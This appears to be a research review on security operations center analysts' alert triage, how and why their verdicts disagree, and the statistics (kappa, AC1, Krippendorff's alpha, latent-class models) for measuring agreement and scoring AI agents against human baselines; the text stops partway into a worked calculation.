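# Human analyst baselines and disagreement between analysts in security operations

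## How analysts judge alerts and where verdicts can differ

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems, judges the alerts its security tools raise, and starts the response to attacks. Some organisations run their own SOC, while others buy the service from a managed provider that monitors many customers at once. Analysts spend much of their day judging alerts. For each alert, they gather some evidence and record a verdict, which is the category that best fits what happened, such as malicious, benign or uncertain.

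Testing whether AI agents can judge alerts as well as people requires a human baseline, a measured human score to compare with the agent's. But experienced analysts often give different verdicts on the same alert, so it is not obvious which answer an agent should match. Whether a disagreement means that someone is wrong depends on how analysts reach their verdicts and what the verdict terms mean.

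### One alert from detection to closure

An alert for port scanning from an internal address may come from an intruder's scan or from one run by the organization's own security team, and the two can look much the same in network traffic. A port is a numbered channel on which a computer accepts connections, and a port scan is a series of attempts to find out which ports are open. Intruders scan from a machine they have taken over to find their next target, while security teams scan their own networks to find weaknesses before an intruder does.

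Firewalls and network sensors write logs, and a central system automatically compares the logs with a set of rules and produces an alert when it finds a match. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) describes an exercise with 12 analysts that used a case from a working European SOC. In that case, 2,034 logged events had produced 15 alerts over four hours. The main clues were the source and destination addresses, the number of hits, and the fact that the firewall had let the traffic through.

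Next comes triage, the first judgement on an alert: close it, or pass it on for investigation. Analysts have often done this from habit and tacit knowledge. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023), in *‘Give Me Structure’*, worked with three senior analysts to write down what a triage analyst should check in a network alert, and arrived at 13 steps in four stages. For the port scan, the stages come to roughly this:

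1. Relevance. How specific is the rule that fired, how old is it, and does the address lie in the part of the network that the SOC has agreed to monitor? A generic scanning rule is weak evidence on its own.
2. Other alerts. How often has this rule fired for this machine before, and how did colleagues close those alerts? Did the machine set off anything else around the same time, such as an alert for password guessing?
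3. Context. Connection logs and packet counts can reveal whether the scanned machines answered. The analyst also looks up what the machines are for and whether their behaviour changed afterwards.
4. Evidence of an attack. What tool produced the scan, is the source a known scanner, did anything succeed, and is this something the affected organisation wants to hear about?

In the case Moosmann and colleagues used, one lookup in the SOC's asset database is almost enough to decide the verdict. The database lists the source address as a server running Nessus, a vulnerability scanner, and the scan was scheduled. The researchers grade the alert as trivial for an analyst who has that context and as worth further analysis for one who does not.

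If the database has no entry, the analyst escalates the alert to a more senior colleague, who asks the machine's owner about it, reads more logs, and establishes how far any intrusion reached. The alert may turn out to be malicious or benign. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied the SOC of a supercomputing center in Illinois and found 384 internal addresses whose scanning alerts they could not immediately explain. These included web crawlers, scanners that other departments ran without properly informing the SOC, and scanners that SOC members had set up themselves but poorly documented.

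At the same center in November 2021, a server started scanning because an intruder had entered through a database account with no password. The first alert came at 03:44, two minutes after the break-in, when the server contacted 250 outside machines within five seconds. An analyst recognised the incident and disconnected the server at 07:11. About an hour later, the team had confirmation that a downloaded file was malicious. In late December, the team copied the server for forensic work.

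The last step is closure. The analyst picks a category from a list, usually adds a comment, and the alert leaves the queue.

### Verdict categories and the benign trigger

Yang and colleagues use four definitions. In a true attack, the attacker compromised the system or caused damage. In an attack attempt, the attacker tried and failed. A false positive is harmless activity that a tool wrongly identified as an attack. A benign trigger is an alert that correctly detects the behaviour it was written for, but the behaviour has a legitimate explanation. The scheduled Nessus scan is a benign trigger because the rule looks for port scans and correctly detected one.

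Of 14.4 million alerts from December 2020 to July 2022, they linked 0.01% to true attacks, 27% to attack attempts and 49% to benign triggers. They left the remaining 24% as unknown.

The term "benign trigger" came out of interviews with 21 practitioners in seven SOCs, reported in *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022). One practitioner put the share of false positives at 99%, but further questions showed that most of these were benign triggers, so the figure is a poor measure of how well the detection tools work. Another, asked whether alarms were accurate, answered that "it depends on how you perceive a FP". A customer who already knows about the activity will call the alarm a false positive, even if the tool did what it should.

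Moosmann and colleagues note that the field has no agreed definition of a false positive, and they count the Nessus scan as one. Their own cases also show that the label is hard to apply. They list an alert about a routine Windows connectivity check as a trivial false positive, but add in a footnote that the machine should never have produced such traffic, which makes the alert "a true alarm".

Commercial products and services also differ in the classifications they use. Microsoft requires analysts to choose one of five when they close an incident in Sentinel, its central monitoring product. *Reduce time to response with classification* (Saban, 2022) describes three for Microsoft's Defender product. *Investigation, Alert, and Incident Selections* (2025), from the managed provider Expel, has a longer list, with separate categories for testing, failed attacks and IT misconfiguration.

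| Scheme | The organisation's own scanner | An attack that failed | A rule that misfired | Too little evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Benign trigger | Attack attempt | False positive | Unknown |
| Expel | Benign, or testing | Attack failed | False positive | Inconclusive |
| Microsoft (Sentinel) | Benign positive | No category of its own | False positive, of two kinds | Undetermined |
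| Saban (Defender) | Informational, expected activity | No category of its own | False positive | No category of its own |
| Moosmann and colleagues | False positive | No category of its own | False positive | No category of its own |

Two analysts can agree that an alert came from a scheduled scan by the Nessus server and that nobody needs to act, yet one may record a false positive and the other an expected activity. The choice of label matters because, as Saban explains, the team does not want to see a false positive again but does want to see an expected activity again, in case a real attacker causes it next time. But a study that counts matching labels would score these two analysts as disagreeing, although they judged the event the same way.

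Coarse categories can hide disagreement between analysts. In the experiment by Kersten and colleagues, analysts could label an alert only "interesting" or "not interesting". If one analyst thought a scan came from a harmless internal tool and another thought it was a failed attack not worth escalating, both would choose "not interesting", and their disagreement would not appear in the data.

### Four sources of disagreement

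Differing definitions are the easiest source of disagreement to remove, since a shared list with written rules resolves most of it. The rules can be arbitrary. Expel's analysts label a harmless file as a potentially unwanted program only if at least two of nine named antivirus products classify it that way; otherwise they close the alert as a possible policy violation. An analyst from a SOC without that rule could have the same facts about the file and still pick the other label.

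Analysts also differ in the evidence they gather. Kersten and colleagues describe an alert, based on the fingerprint of an encrypted connection, for possible Dridex, a family of banking malware. Two analysts dismissed it because such alerts had usually been false in their experience and this connection contained only nine packets. Others, who were following the 13 steps, checked the surrounding alerts, found a related one that pointed to an attack, and escalated. One of them had also expected a false alert, remarking that such alerts are "never interesting for us", but escalated because of the extra evidence.

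Analysts also need local knowledge that they can't get from the logs, however carefully they read them. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a sudden flood of ICMP traffic, the control messages that network devices exchange. The networking team, which sat beside the SOC, had no idea what it was. Somebody had deployed a new security tool without telling anyone. An analyst who knew about the tool would have closed the alert in seconds, but without that knowledge it was right to investigate. In managed SOCs the gap can be permanent, since customers decide which logs they share and may classify their network diagrams as secret. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners, who named organisation-specific knowledge among the things that language models lack too.

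Verdicts can also differ because analysts tolerate different amounts of risk. Two analysts with the same definitions, evidence and background may agree that an alert is probably harmless but disagree about whether "probably" is enough to close it. In the experiment by Kersten and colleagues, one analyst found that almost every step pointed to a harmless scan, but could not observe how the target machine had behaved and escalated the alert so that a senior colleague could check. Kersten and colleagues scored this as an error. Escalating might be sound policy in a SOC where a missed attack would do far more harm than taking ten minutes of a senior colleague's time.

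Incentives shift this threshold. An interviewee of Alahmadi and colleagues said that analysts at managed providers raise a great many alarms with customers, mostly because they are afraid not to. Judging staff by the number of tickets they close has the opposite effect. Goals also differ within a single SOC. Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) found "inherent disagreements" between SOC managers and their analysts in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*.

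Analysts also make plain mistakes. One dismissed a real sign of malware because the connection had fewer than 50 packets, a cut-off meant for a different type of attack. Such mistakes account for only some of the disagreement between analysts, and counting mismatched verdicts does not distinguish them from other causes.

### Tier-one and tier-two analysts

Many SOCs sort their analysts into tiers. In the common version, tier one does the initial triage, tier two investigates incidents, and tier three does forensics and hunts for threats that have not triggered an alert. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) uses this version.

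Tier labels mean different things at different SOCs. At the SOC in Eindhoven where Kersten and colleagues ran their experiment, tier-one analysts are interns from a university security programme who stay for four to six months. Packt's *security operations center roles* describes a tier-one analyst as someone with a couple of years' experience who does basic investigations and mitigations that other SOCs reserve for tier two. It also warns that every organisation has its own names for the roles. Fluency Security's *Rethinking the SOC Three-Tier Model*, a vendor's proposal, redefines tier one as "validation" and rejects the idea that it is merely a triage desk.

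Team size and authority explain some of the variation. The supercomputing center's SOC has nine members, few enough that an analyst can ask a colleague directly. An analyst at one managed provider told Alahmadi and colleagues that the team could notify customers but had no authority to shut down communications, whereas the analyst in Illinois cut off the compromised server directly. Analysts also often investigate together. In the Illinois reports that named the analysts, 65% of the true attacks had needed two or more. "As good as a tier-one analyst" can therefore mean as good as a student in the third month of an internship or as good as an employee who contains attacks, and "as good as a tier-two analyst" may compare an agent with one member of a group that works together.

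### Severity and recommended action

Analysts can agree on a verdict and still disagree about how serious an event is or what to do about it. Microsoft Sentinel records severity in a separate field from the closing classification. In one case from the exercise by Moosmann and colleagues, an internal machine tried to contact an attacker's control server, and a network defence blocked the attempt. Analysts could all call this a true positive, but one might rate its severity low because the block worked, while another might rate it high because something on the machine made the attempt.

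The right response also depends on what the organisation has agreed to do. Kersten and colleagues give the example of a malware alert that turns out to be adware on a desktop computer, where the agreed response in some organisations is to do nothing. Expel's definition of a failed attack allows for further protective steps or none, depending on how ordinary the attack was. A person or an agent can therefore correctly identify what happened and still recommend a response that the organisation does not want.

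### Accuracy and agreement

An analyst's verdict can be checked against what happened, to measure accuracy, or against another analyst's verdict, to measure agreement. Ndichu and colleagues formalize this distinction by giving each alert a true label, *y*, and a label assigned by an analyst, *ŷ*. An analyst's accuracy is the share of alerts on which *ŷ* equals *y*. Raw agreement between two analysts is the share on which they assign the same label, whether or not it is correct.

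Analysts' accuracy and their rate of agreement cannot be calculated from each other. If two analysts each get 90 of 100 alerts right in a two-way choice, they agree on all 100 when they make the same ten mistakes and on only 80 when their mistakes never coincide. Both figures can also mislead when attacks are rare. If true attacks are behind 0.01% of alerts, as in Illinois, two analysts who closed every alert as harmless would always agree and would appear to be right about 99.99% of the time, while missing every known attack. This is one reason researchers use kappa, a family of statistics that correct for chance agreement.

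Some studies report agreement with a senior analyst as accuracy. Kersten and colleagues scored tier-one analysts on 50 alerts that a tier-two analyst had labelled. The labels are probably correct for the alerts from attacks the researchers had planted, since the number labelled "interesting" equals the number planted. The other 28 alerts came from a real network, and their labels are one experienced analyst's opinion.

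Better answer keys are hard to get because the truth about a real alert is often never established. Even when an attack is confirmed, investigators may not learn all the details. Yang and colleagues read the Illinois SOC's reports on 227 successful attacks over twenty years. The investigators had identified the break-in method in 78% of them, the attacker's address in 67% and the starting time in 54%. For the 28 attacks with usable dates, the investigation took 53 days on average.

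No SOC can put that much work into an ordinary alert, and in Illinois nearly 14,000 alerts a day remained after automatic blocking. Evidence was also lost, because the monitoring tool merged many scanning alerts into summaries that omitted the scanned addresses, and after two years the SOC deleted the connection logs that could have restored them. When the researchers went through the alert categories with two of the SOC's own analysts, almost a quarter of the alerts were still unexplained. The researchers note that some of these could be real attacks that the team missed.

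## Measuring agreement between analysts

SOCs rarely confirm whether an ordinary alert was a real threat, so many studies compare analysts' verdicts with each other. Inter-rater agreement measures how closely different people's judgements of the same case match, and intra-rater agreement measures how closely one person's judgement matches their own earlier one. The same statistics work for both, provided the raters judge separately. Researchers have to arrange this in a SOC, because analysts routinely look up how colleagues closed similar alerts.

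### Two analysts

Raw agreement (pₒ) is the share of verdicts that match. When a vendor reports how often its agent matches its analysts, the figure is usually raw agreement. But raw agreement can be high by chance. Two people who each close a random 98% of alerts will match on about 96%.

Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance. When the only choice is between flagging an alert and closing it,

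pₑ = f₁f₂ + (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

where f₁ and f₂ are the shares of alerts that the two analysts flag. The product f₁f₂ is the probability that both flag an alert if each keeps to their usual rate but ignores what the alert contains, and the other product is the probability that both close it. With more than two verdicts, pₑ is a sum of such products, one for each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance level, and negative for anything worse.

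Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreement, since its formula can be written as 1 − (1 − pₒ)/(1 − pₑ). A kappa of 0.69 means that the raters disagreed 31% as often as expected by chance.

### Several analysts and missing verdicts

With three or more analysts it is less obvious what agreement means. One could require all of them to match, or only a majority. The usual choice is to average over every possible pair, and Fleiss' kappa does this. Let N be the number of alerts, R the number of analysts who judge each alert, and nᵢₖ the number of analysts who give alert i the verdict k. The share of pairs that agree on alert i is

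Aᵢ = Σₖ nᵢₖ(nᵢₖ − 1) / (R(R − 1))

where Σₖ means a sum over all verdicts. If four of five analysts call an alert malicious and one calls it benign, six of the ten pairs agree and Aᵢ is 0.6. The average of Aᵢ over all N alerts is pₒ. Chance agreement is pₑ = Σₖ sₖ², where sₖ is the share of all N × R verdicts that fall in category k, and the two figures go into the same formula as Cohen's.

Fleiss' kappa calculates chance agreement from the analysts' pooled flagging rate, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each analyst's own rate. The two statistics can therefore differ for the same pair of analysts, but the difference is small unless the two flag at very different rates.

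Fleiss' kappa in its basic form needs the same number of verdicts on every alert. Real data has gaps, because analysts change shifts or run out of time. Krippendorff's alpha allows for them by counting disagreements among whatever verdicts exist:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ nᵢₖ(mᵢ − nᵢₖ) / (mᵢ − 1)

Dₑ = Σₖ nₖ(n − nₖ) / (n(n − 1))

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alert i has mᵢ verdicts, and nₖ of the n verdicts in total fall in category k. Alerts with a single verdict are excluded because there is nothing to compare. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing among these statistics, equates alpha for two raters with Cohen's kappa. But alpha pools the verdicts, as Fleiss' kappa does, so it can differ from Cohen's kappa.

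Alpha can be calculated when some verdicts are missing, but it does not correct for any bias this causes. If analysts skip the alerts they find hard, the remaining verdicts will agree more than a full set would have. A verdict of "undetermined" is a judgement rather than a missing verdict, and it belongs in the calculation as its own category. All these formulas treat every disagreement as equally bad, so studies of ordered scales such as severity often use weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.

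A single agreement figure for a group can hide one member who classifies differently from the rest. Vanbelle and colleagues give an example in which five obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart recordings as normal or abnormal. Pairs agree on 73% of the recordings on average, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.44. But one obstetrician calls 12 recordings abnormal, while the others each call six to nine abnormal. Without that obstetrician, average agreement is 88% and kappa is 0.74. The 95% confidence interval around the 0.44 is also wide, from 0.20 to 0.67, because there are so few recordings.

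### When attacks are rare

Suppose two analysts judge 1,000 alerts. Each flags 20, and they have 10 flagged alerts in common. Each has therefore flagged 10 that the other closed, and they both closed the remaining 970. They agree on 980 alerts, so raw agreement is 98%. Chance agreement is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608, which gives

κ = (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) ≈ 0.49

An agent that closes every alert without examining it matches each analyst on the 980 alerts that the analyst closed, so its raw agreement with either analyst is 98%, the same as the analysts' agreement with each other. Its chance agreement with each analyst is 0 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.98 = 0.98, so its kappa is 0.

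This does happen with human raters. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study that used social media comments to track harms from AI, kappa was 0.000 on subsets where one annotator chose the dominant label every time. According to *ragR* (2026), a paper on software for evaluating AI-generated answers, kappa is undefined if both raters always choose the dominant label, because chance agreement is then 1 and the formula divides zero by zero.

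However, kappa falls as one category comes to dominate, even if the analysts are as skilled as before. Suppose two analysts each catch 90% of attacks and correctly close 90% of harmless alerts, and their errors are independent. They agree on 82% of alerts regardless of how many are attacks. If half the alerts are attacks, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. If 1% are attacks, each analyst flags 10.8% of the alerts, so chance agreement rises to about 81% and kappa falls to 0.07.

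Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Whether it is a defect, as many consider it, depends partly on what one wants to know. Vanbelle and colleagues explain that kappa behaves like a measure of reliability, meaning how well raters can tell cases apart within a particular population, which is harder when nearly all the cases are alike. In the queue with 1% attacks, each analyst flags 108 alerts per 1,000, but they have only 18 flags in common. One analyst's flag is therefore a poor guide to the other's, and a low kappa describes that fairly. It doesn't support conclusions about how skilled the analysts are, or comparisons between studies with different base rates. A kappa from the Eindhoven experiment, where nearly half the alerts were planted attacks, would mean little at the Illinois center, where hardly any were true attacks.

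The best-known alternative is AC1, by the statistician Kilem Gwet. It has the same form as kappa, but for two verdicts its chance agreement is

pₑ = 2f(1 − f)

where f is the average of the two analysts' flagging shares. This quantity shrinks as one category takes over, so AC1 stays close to raw agreement. Unterbusch, Sadeghi and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Needs in App Reviews*, had pairs of annotators label 485 reviews for whether the user wanted something explained. The annotators agreed on 95% of the reviews, with a kappa of 0.495 and an AC1 of 0.945. Unterbusch and colleagues considered AC1 the more meaningful figure and judged the labels reliable. That may be fine for the common category. But at least one annotator had marked 37 of the reviews as containing such a need, and on only 13 of those did the other annotator concur.

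For alert triage, the example of the 1,000 alerts exposes a weakness in AC1:

| Pair | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 | Agreement on flagged alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two analysts | 98% | 0.49 | 0.979 | 50% |
| An analyst and an agent that closes everything | 98% | 0 | 0.980 | 0% |

The agent that ignores every alert scores slightly better on AC1 than a fellow analyst does. Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025), in *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*, found a similar weakness in AC1 when they simulated seizure detection in newborns. They built panels of 30 simulated raters, some accurate and some deliberately poor, and tested whether swapping a rater into the panel lowered its agreement. When the two categories were equally common, the test scored about 0.99 at separating good raters from poor ones, using either Fleiss' kappa or AC1. Passing every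 rater would score 0.66. When one category was 25 times as common as the other, the test still scored at least 0.96 with Fleiss' kappa but fell to between 0.80 and 0.85 with AC1.

A better remedy is to report agreement on flagged alerts separately. Statisticians call it positive agreement:

positive agreement = 2c / (F₁ + F₂)

where c is the number of alerts that both analysts flag, and F₁ and F₂ are the numbers that each flags. For the two analysts this is 20/40, or 50%: when one flags an alert, there is an even chance that the other does too. The matching figure for closed alerts is 99%. Raw agreement is a weighted average of the two, and when flags are rare nearly all the weight falls on the closed alerts. A study that prints the four underlying counts (10, 10, 10 and 970) lets readers work out any of these statistics for themselves.

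The kappa of 0.49 is imprecise because it depends mostly on the 30 alerts, out of a thousand, that at least one analyst flagged. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

Many papers describe kappa values in words, using bands that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977: 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch themselves acknowledged the bands were arbitrary. The bands don't account for the consequences of a disagreement or for the base rate. The two analysts who were right 90% of the time would have "substantial" agreement on a balanced set of alerts and "slight" agreement on a queue with 1% attacks. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, the bands also don't apply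 to AC1, because AC1 values are not comparable with kappa values. Unterbusch and colleagues applied the bands to both statistics, and the same labels showed "moderate" agreement by one and nearly perfect agreement by the other.

### Scoring an agent against an imperfect analyst

Evaluations of agents often treat an analyst's verdict as the correct answer, or reference label. If the analyst is sometimes wrong, the agent's score may not match its true accuracy.

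Suppose there are two possible verdicts. The analyst is right with probability a, the agent is right with probability q, and whether one is right has no bearing on whether the other is. They agree if both are right, which has probability aq. They also agree if both are wrong, because with only two verdicts there is only one wrong answer to give, and this has probability (1 − a)(1 − q). The agent's expected score is therefore

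aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

If the analyst is right 90% of the time (a = 0.90), an agent that is always right scores only 90%, because it loses a point whenever it correctly disagrees with the analyst. An agent as accurate as the analyst scores 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%. An agent that copies the analyst scores 100%, although it is right only 90% of the time. The formula does not cover this last agent because it assumes independent errors, and the agent repeats the analyst's errors.

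An agent can agree with a human analyst more often than two analysts agree with each other. Two analysts who are each right on 90% of alerts, with independent errors, would match on 82% of them, but a better agent could legitimately match either analyst on up to 90%. A score well above 90% would be suspicious, because an agent with independent errors would not be expected to reach it without sharing some of the analyst's mistakes.

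Shared errors greatly change the score. If c is now the probability that the agent and the analyst are both wrong on the same alert, the score is a + q − 1 + 2c, whether or not their errors are independent. If both are 90% accurate, c can range from 0 to 0.10, and the score from 80% to 100%. With the same analyst, an agent that is only 85% accurate but makes every mistake the analyst makes scores 95%, while an agent that is always right scores 90%.

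Errors can coincide without any copying, because some alerts are harder than others. If both parties always get the easy half of the alerts right, and each is independently right 80% of the time on the other half, both are still 90% accurate overall, but they agree on 84% of alerts instead of 82%. Having more possible verdicts lowers agreement, since two wrong parties may pick different wrong answers. The formula also uses one overall accuracy for each party. If an analyst is better at recognising harmless alerts than attacks, the calculation has to treat the two groups separately and weight them by the base rate.

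When attacks are rare, errors in the reference labels distort some measures more than others. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated a classifier that correctly identifies 80% of positive cases and 80% of negative ones, and scored it against labels with errors. If 10% of items are positive and 10% of labels are wrong, independently of the classifier, it still appears to get 79% of the negatives right, but its apparent success on positives falls to 50%. This is because half of the items labeled positive are really negative. An agent that detects 80% of attacks would therefore appear to miss half of them.

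Foody found that independent errors usually make a classifier look worse than it is and strongly correlated errors make it look better. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which a test that catches 80% of cases appears to catch 96% when the reference test finds only half of the cases and the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 among the sick.

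Ranking agents is safer if they all share the reference's errors to the same degree. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports simulations in which the estimated difference between two tests was strongly biased only when one test's errors correlated strongly with the reference's and the other's did not. A similar bias could arise if a SOC compared an agent trained on the SOC's past verdicts with one never exposed to them. The trained agent would have an advantage unrelated to how well it detects attacks.

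Analysts' verdicts are still the right standard for testing whether an agent predicts what a SOC's analysts would decide. But the resulting score is misleading if someone presents it as the share of alerts the agent gets right.

### What adjudication and statistical models can recover

Combining several analysts' opinions can produce better labels. If three analysts are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. Keeping only the alerts on which all three agree gives labels that are 99.9% correct, but discards 27% of the alerts, probably the difficult ones. Analysts can also discuss alerts to agree on a label, but Kljajic and colleagues warn that joint review takes a lot of work and that a few people on the panel can sway the result.

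How well adjudication works depends on why the analysts disagreed. A vote can outweigh one analyst's mistake. A reviewer with access to the asset database can settle a dispute that came from missing local knowledge, and a written definition can settle one about what a label means. When analysts agree on the facts but tolerate different amounts of risk, there is no correct answer, though a senior reviewer can set a policy.

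Majority voting gives every analyst the same weight, so it ignores useful information if some are more accurate than others. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the true answers. It uses a latent-class model, which treats the true category as a hidden variable and infers it from the pattern of answers. The calculation can start from a guess at the true verdicts, such as the majority vote. It estimates each analyst's error rates against that guess, uses those rates to recompute the probability that each verdict is correct for each alert, and repeats the two steps until the estimates converge.

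The probability that an alert's true category is k, given the analysts' verdicts, is proportional to

πₖ × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × … × θ_J(k, y_J)

where πₖ is the share of alerts that truly belong to category k, J is the number of analysts, yⱼ is the verdict of analyst j, and θⱼ(k, yⱼ) is the probability that analyst j gives that verdict when the truth is k.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give a numerical example that can be adapted to alerts. Suppose 20% of alerts are malicious. Ana flags 75% of malicious alerts and 40% of benign ones, Ben flags 65% and 30%, and Cleo flags 90% and 20%. On one alert, Ana and Ben say malicious and Cleo says benign. Multiplying the share of alerts that are malicious by the probability of each analyst's answer on a malicious alert gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975. The same calculation for benign gives 0.8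 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The alert has only an 11% chance of being malicious, despite the two-to-one vote, because Ana and Ben raise many false alarms and Cleo seldom misses an attack.

The same arithmetic gives no weight to a rater whose answers don't depend on the truth, such as the agent that closes everything. A biased analyst's answers can still be useful if the bias is consistent. Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to crowdsourced labels for word meanings, with up to 25 labels per item. They obtained high-confidence answers for most items, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. Few SOCs could assign 25 analysts to one alert, and the accuracy of the confidence estimates depends on the model's assumptions.

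*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) sets out the crucial assumption that annotators' answers are independent once the true label is fixed. Analysts who share training, tools and threat feeds are unlikely to satisfy it. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* describes the same problem in medicine, where different tests may measure the same substance or all do worse on mild cases. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a project in which annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names, so they agreed more often on wrong answers.

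The number of analysts limits how many terms for shared errors a model can include. Three analysts choosing between two verdicts can produce eight patterns of votes, and the frequencies of those patterns provide seven independent numbers. The basic model needs all seven to estimate the base rate and two error rates per analyst, so any further term leaves more unknowns than data. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) encountered this problem with veterinary tests in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*. With enough additional analysts, there are enough patterns for researchers to model errors that some of the group share.

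These methods cannot correct an error that every analyst makes. Suppose 5% of alerts come from a technique that no analyst in the SOC recognises, and they all close these alerts as benign. However many analysts vote, the majority will be right on at most 95% of alerts. Adjudication won't help if reviewers look only at conflicting verdicts, because these alerts produce no conflict. A latent-class model would make things worse by adding false confidence. With a base rate of 1% and three analysts modelled as 90% accurate on both malicious and benign alerts, three "benign" votes imply a chance of about 1 in 70,000 that the alert is malicious.

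Finding errors that all the analysts agree on requires evidence they didn't have, such as the record of a planted attack, an additional log source, or the results of a forensic investigation weeks later. Having reviewers check a random sample of unanimous verdicts also helps, provided they have that kind of evidence and not just the information the analysts saw.

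## Experiments in which several analysts judge the same alerts

Researchers have seldom asked several SOC analysts to judge the same alerts separately. Moosmann and colleagues searched two decades of literature and found 257 documents that touched on the subject, of which only 55 were peer-reviewed papers with a user study. Most of those relied on interviews, and just seven included a hands-on exercise. They counted only one that asked working analysts both to judge alerts and to justify their verdicts, but they left out the 2023 Eindhoven experiment by Kersten and colleagues, whose analysts also wrote down their reasons. There seem to be only three experiments with published scores for working analysts on shared alerts, and they come from two SOCs.

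### Twelve analysts and six real cases

In April 2025, Moosmann and colleagues recruited 12 full-time analysts from one SOC in German-speaking Europe. Most had more than ten years' experience in IT, but none had worked as a SOC analyst for more than three years, and four had done so for less than six months.

The analysts sat in the same room but could not talk to each other. Each had 30 minutes to work through six cases that the SOC had handled some weeks earlier. They had a cheat sheet and their normal access to the SOC's central monitoring product, case-management system and asset database. They could not use AI, which the SOC did not use in its daily work either. For each case they had to decide whether the alarm was true or false and explain why in their own words.

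The researchers chose the cases for variety and checked the answers against the SOC's incident records. Of the 72 decisions, 60 were correct (83%), nine were wrong and three were missing. An analyst who called every alarm false would have scored 67%, because the researchers counted four of the six cases as false alarms.

| Case | Researchers' answer | Analysts answering "true" | Analysts answering "false" | No answer | Correct explanations |
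|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scheduled vulnerability scan | False | 0 | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| 2. Developers' network traffic | False | 0 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Blocked contact with an attacker's control server | True | 9 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 4. Windows connectivity check | False | 3 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| 5. Repeated Wi-Fi transmissions | False | 2 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 6. Quarantined PowerShell script | True | 10 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

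The explanations were much worse than the verdicts. Moosmann and colleagues report that only 22 of the 72 decisions had both a correct verdict and a correct explanation, although their case-by-case results add up to 23.

The gap between verdicts and reasons is widest in Case 2. A firewall rule written for developers had raised alerts about traffic that the organisation explicitly allowed. All 11 analysts who answered called it a false alarm, but only one gave the right reason, "developer test". Another wrote "download Ubuntu", but this SOC treats software downloads as true alarms because they can hide malicious activity, so that reason supports the opposite verdict.

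In Case 3, some analysts just repeated the alert's name or copied the monitoring product's output. In Case 6, some wrote that the security software had recognised the script as malicious, which was true but would apply to any alert from that software. A better answer pointed out that the script had come from a web browser.

Moosmann and colleagues conclude that the analysts decided mainly by intuition and habit, but concede that some may have known the reason and expressed it badly, since analysts rarely practise writing such explanations. The results don't show which it was, and having about five minutes per case to investigate, decide and write probably made the explanations worse. Marking the explanations also took some judgement. Three reviewers initially agreed on 82% of the marks, and one reviewer had rejected "developer test" as too vague, so the figure of 22 could easily have been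 a few higher or lower.

### What separated strong and weak performers

The three analysts whom Moosmann and colleagues describe as the strongest came from IT support, networking and software development, but they worked in similar ways. They used several log fields, compared the monitoring data with the asset database, and looked for patterns across events. In Case 6, one of them inferred from the name of a hacking tool and an unfamiliar user account that the script belonged to a penetration test, an attack that an organisation commissions on itself.

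One of the three weakest analysts finished in 18 minutes and was very confident, but had not looked at the addresses or domains in the alerts. Another struggled with the monitoring product's interface, even though the SOC used it every day. These groups are fairly loose, since two of the "strongest" analysts gave only two correct explanations each, fewer than a colleague outside that group.

Neither experience nor confidence seemed to predict good explanations. One participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasoning, while another with a low opinion of their own SOC skills explained several cases correctly. But this finding comes from comparing a few individuals, and it concerns experience in IT generally. Nobody was beyond their third year as an analyst, so the exercise can't show whether a decade of SOC work would help.

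Many participants complained of missing information. Nearly everything they asked for, such as who owned an address or what a machine was for, was in the logs or the asset database. People with the same access therefore don't necessarily see the same evidence. Most participants also felt they had too little time.

Some cases were probably harder than others, though the statistical evidence is weak. Every analyst got Case 1 right, and three got Case 3 wrong. Moosmann and colleagues calculate that a difference at least this large would arise about 8% of the time if the two cases were equally hard. Their figure matches a large-sample approximation, but only three analysts had different results on the two cases, and an exact version of the test gives 25%.

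### Calculating agreement from the published verdicts

The results for each analyst are enough to calculate Krippendorff's alpha, which can handle the three missing answers. The analysts gave 69 verdicts, 24 "true" and 45 "false".

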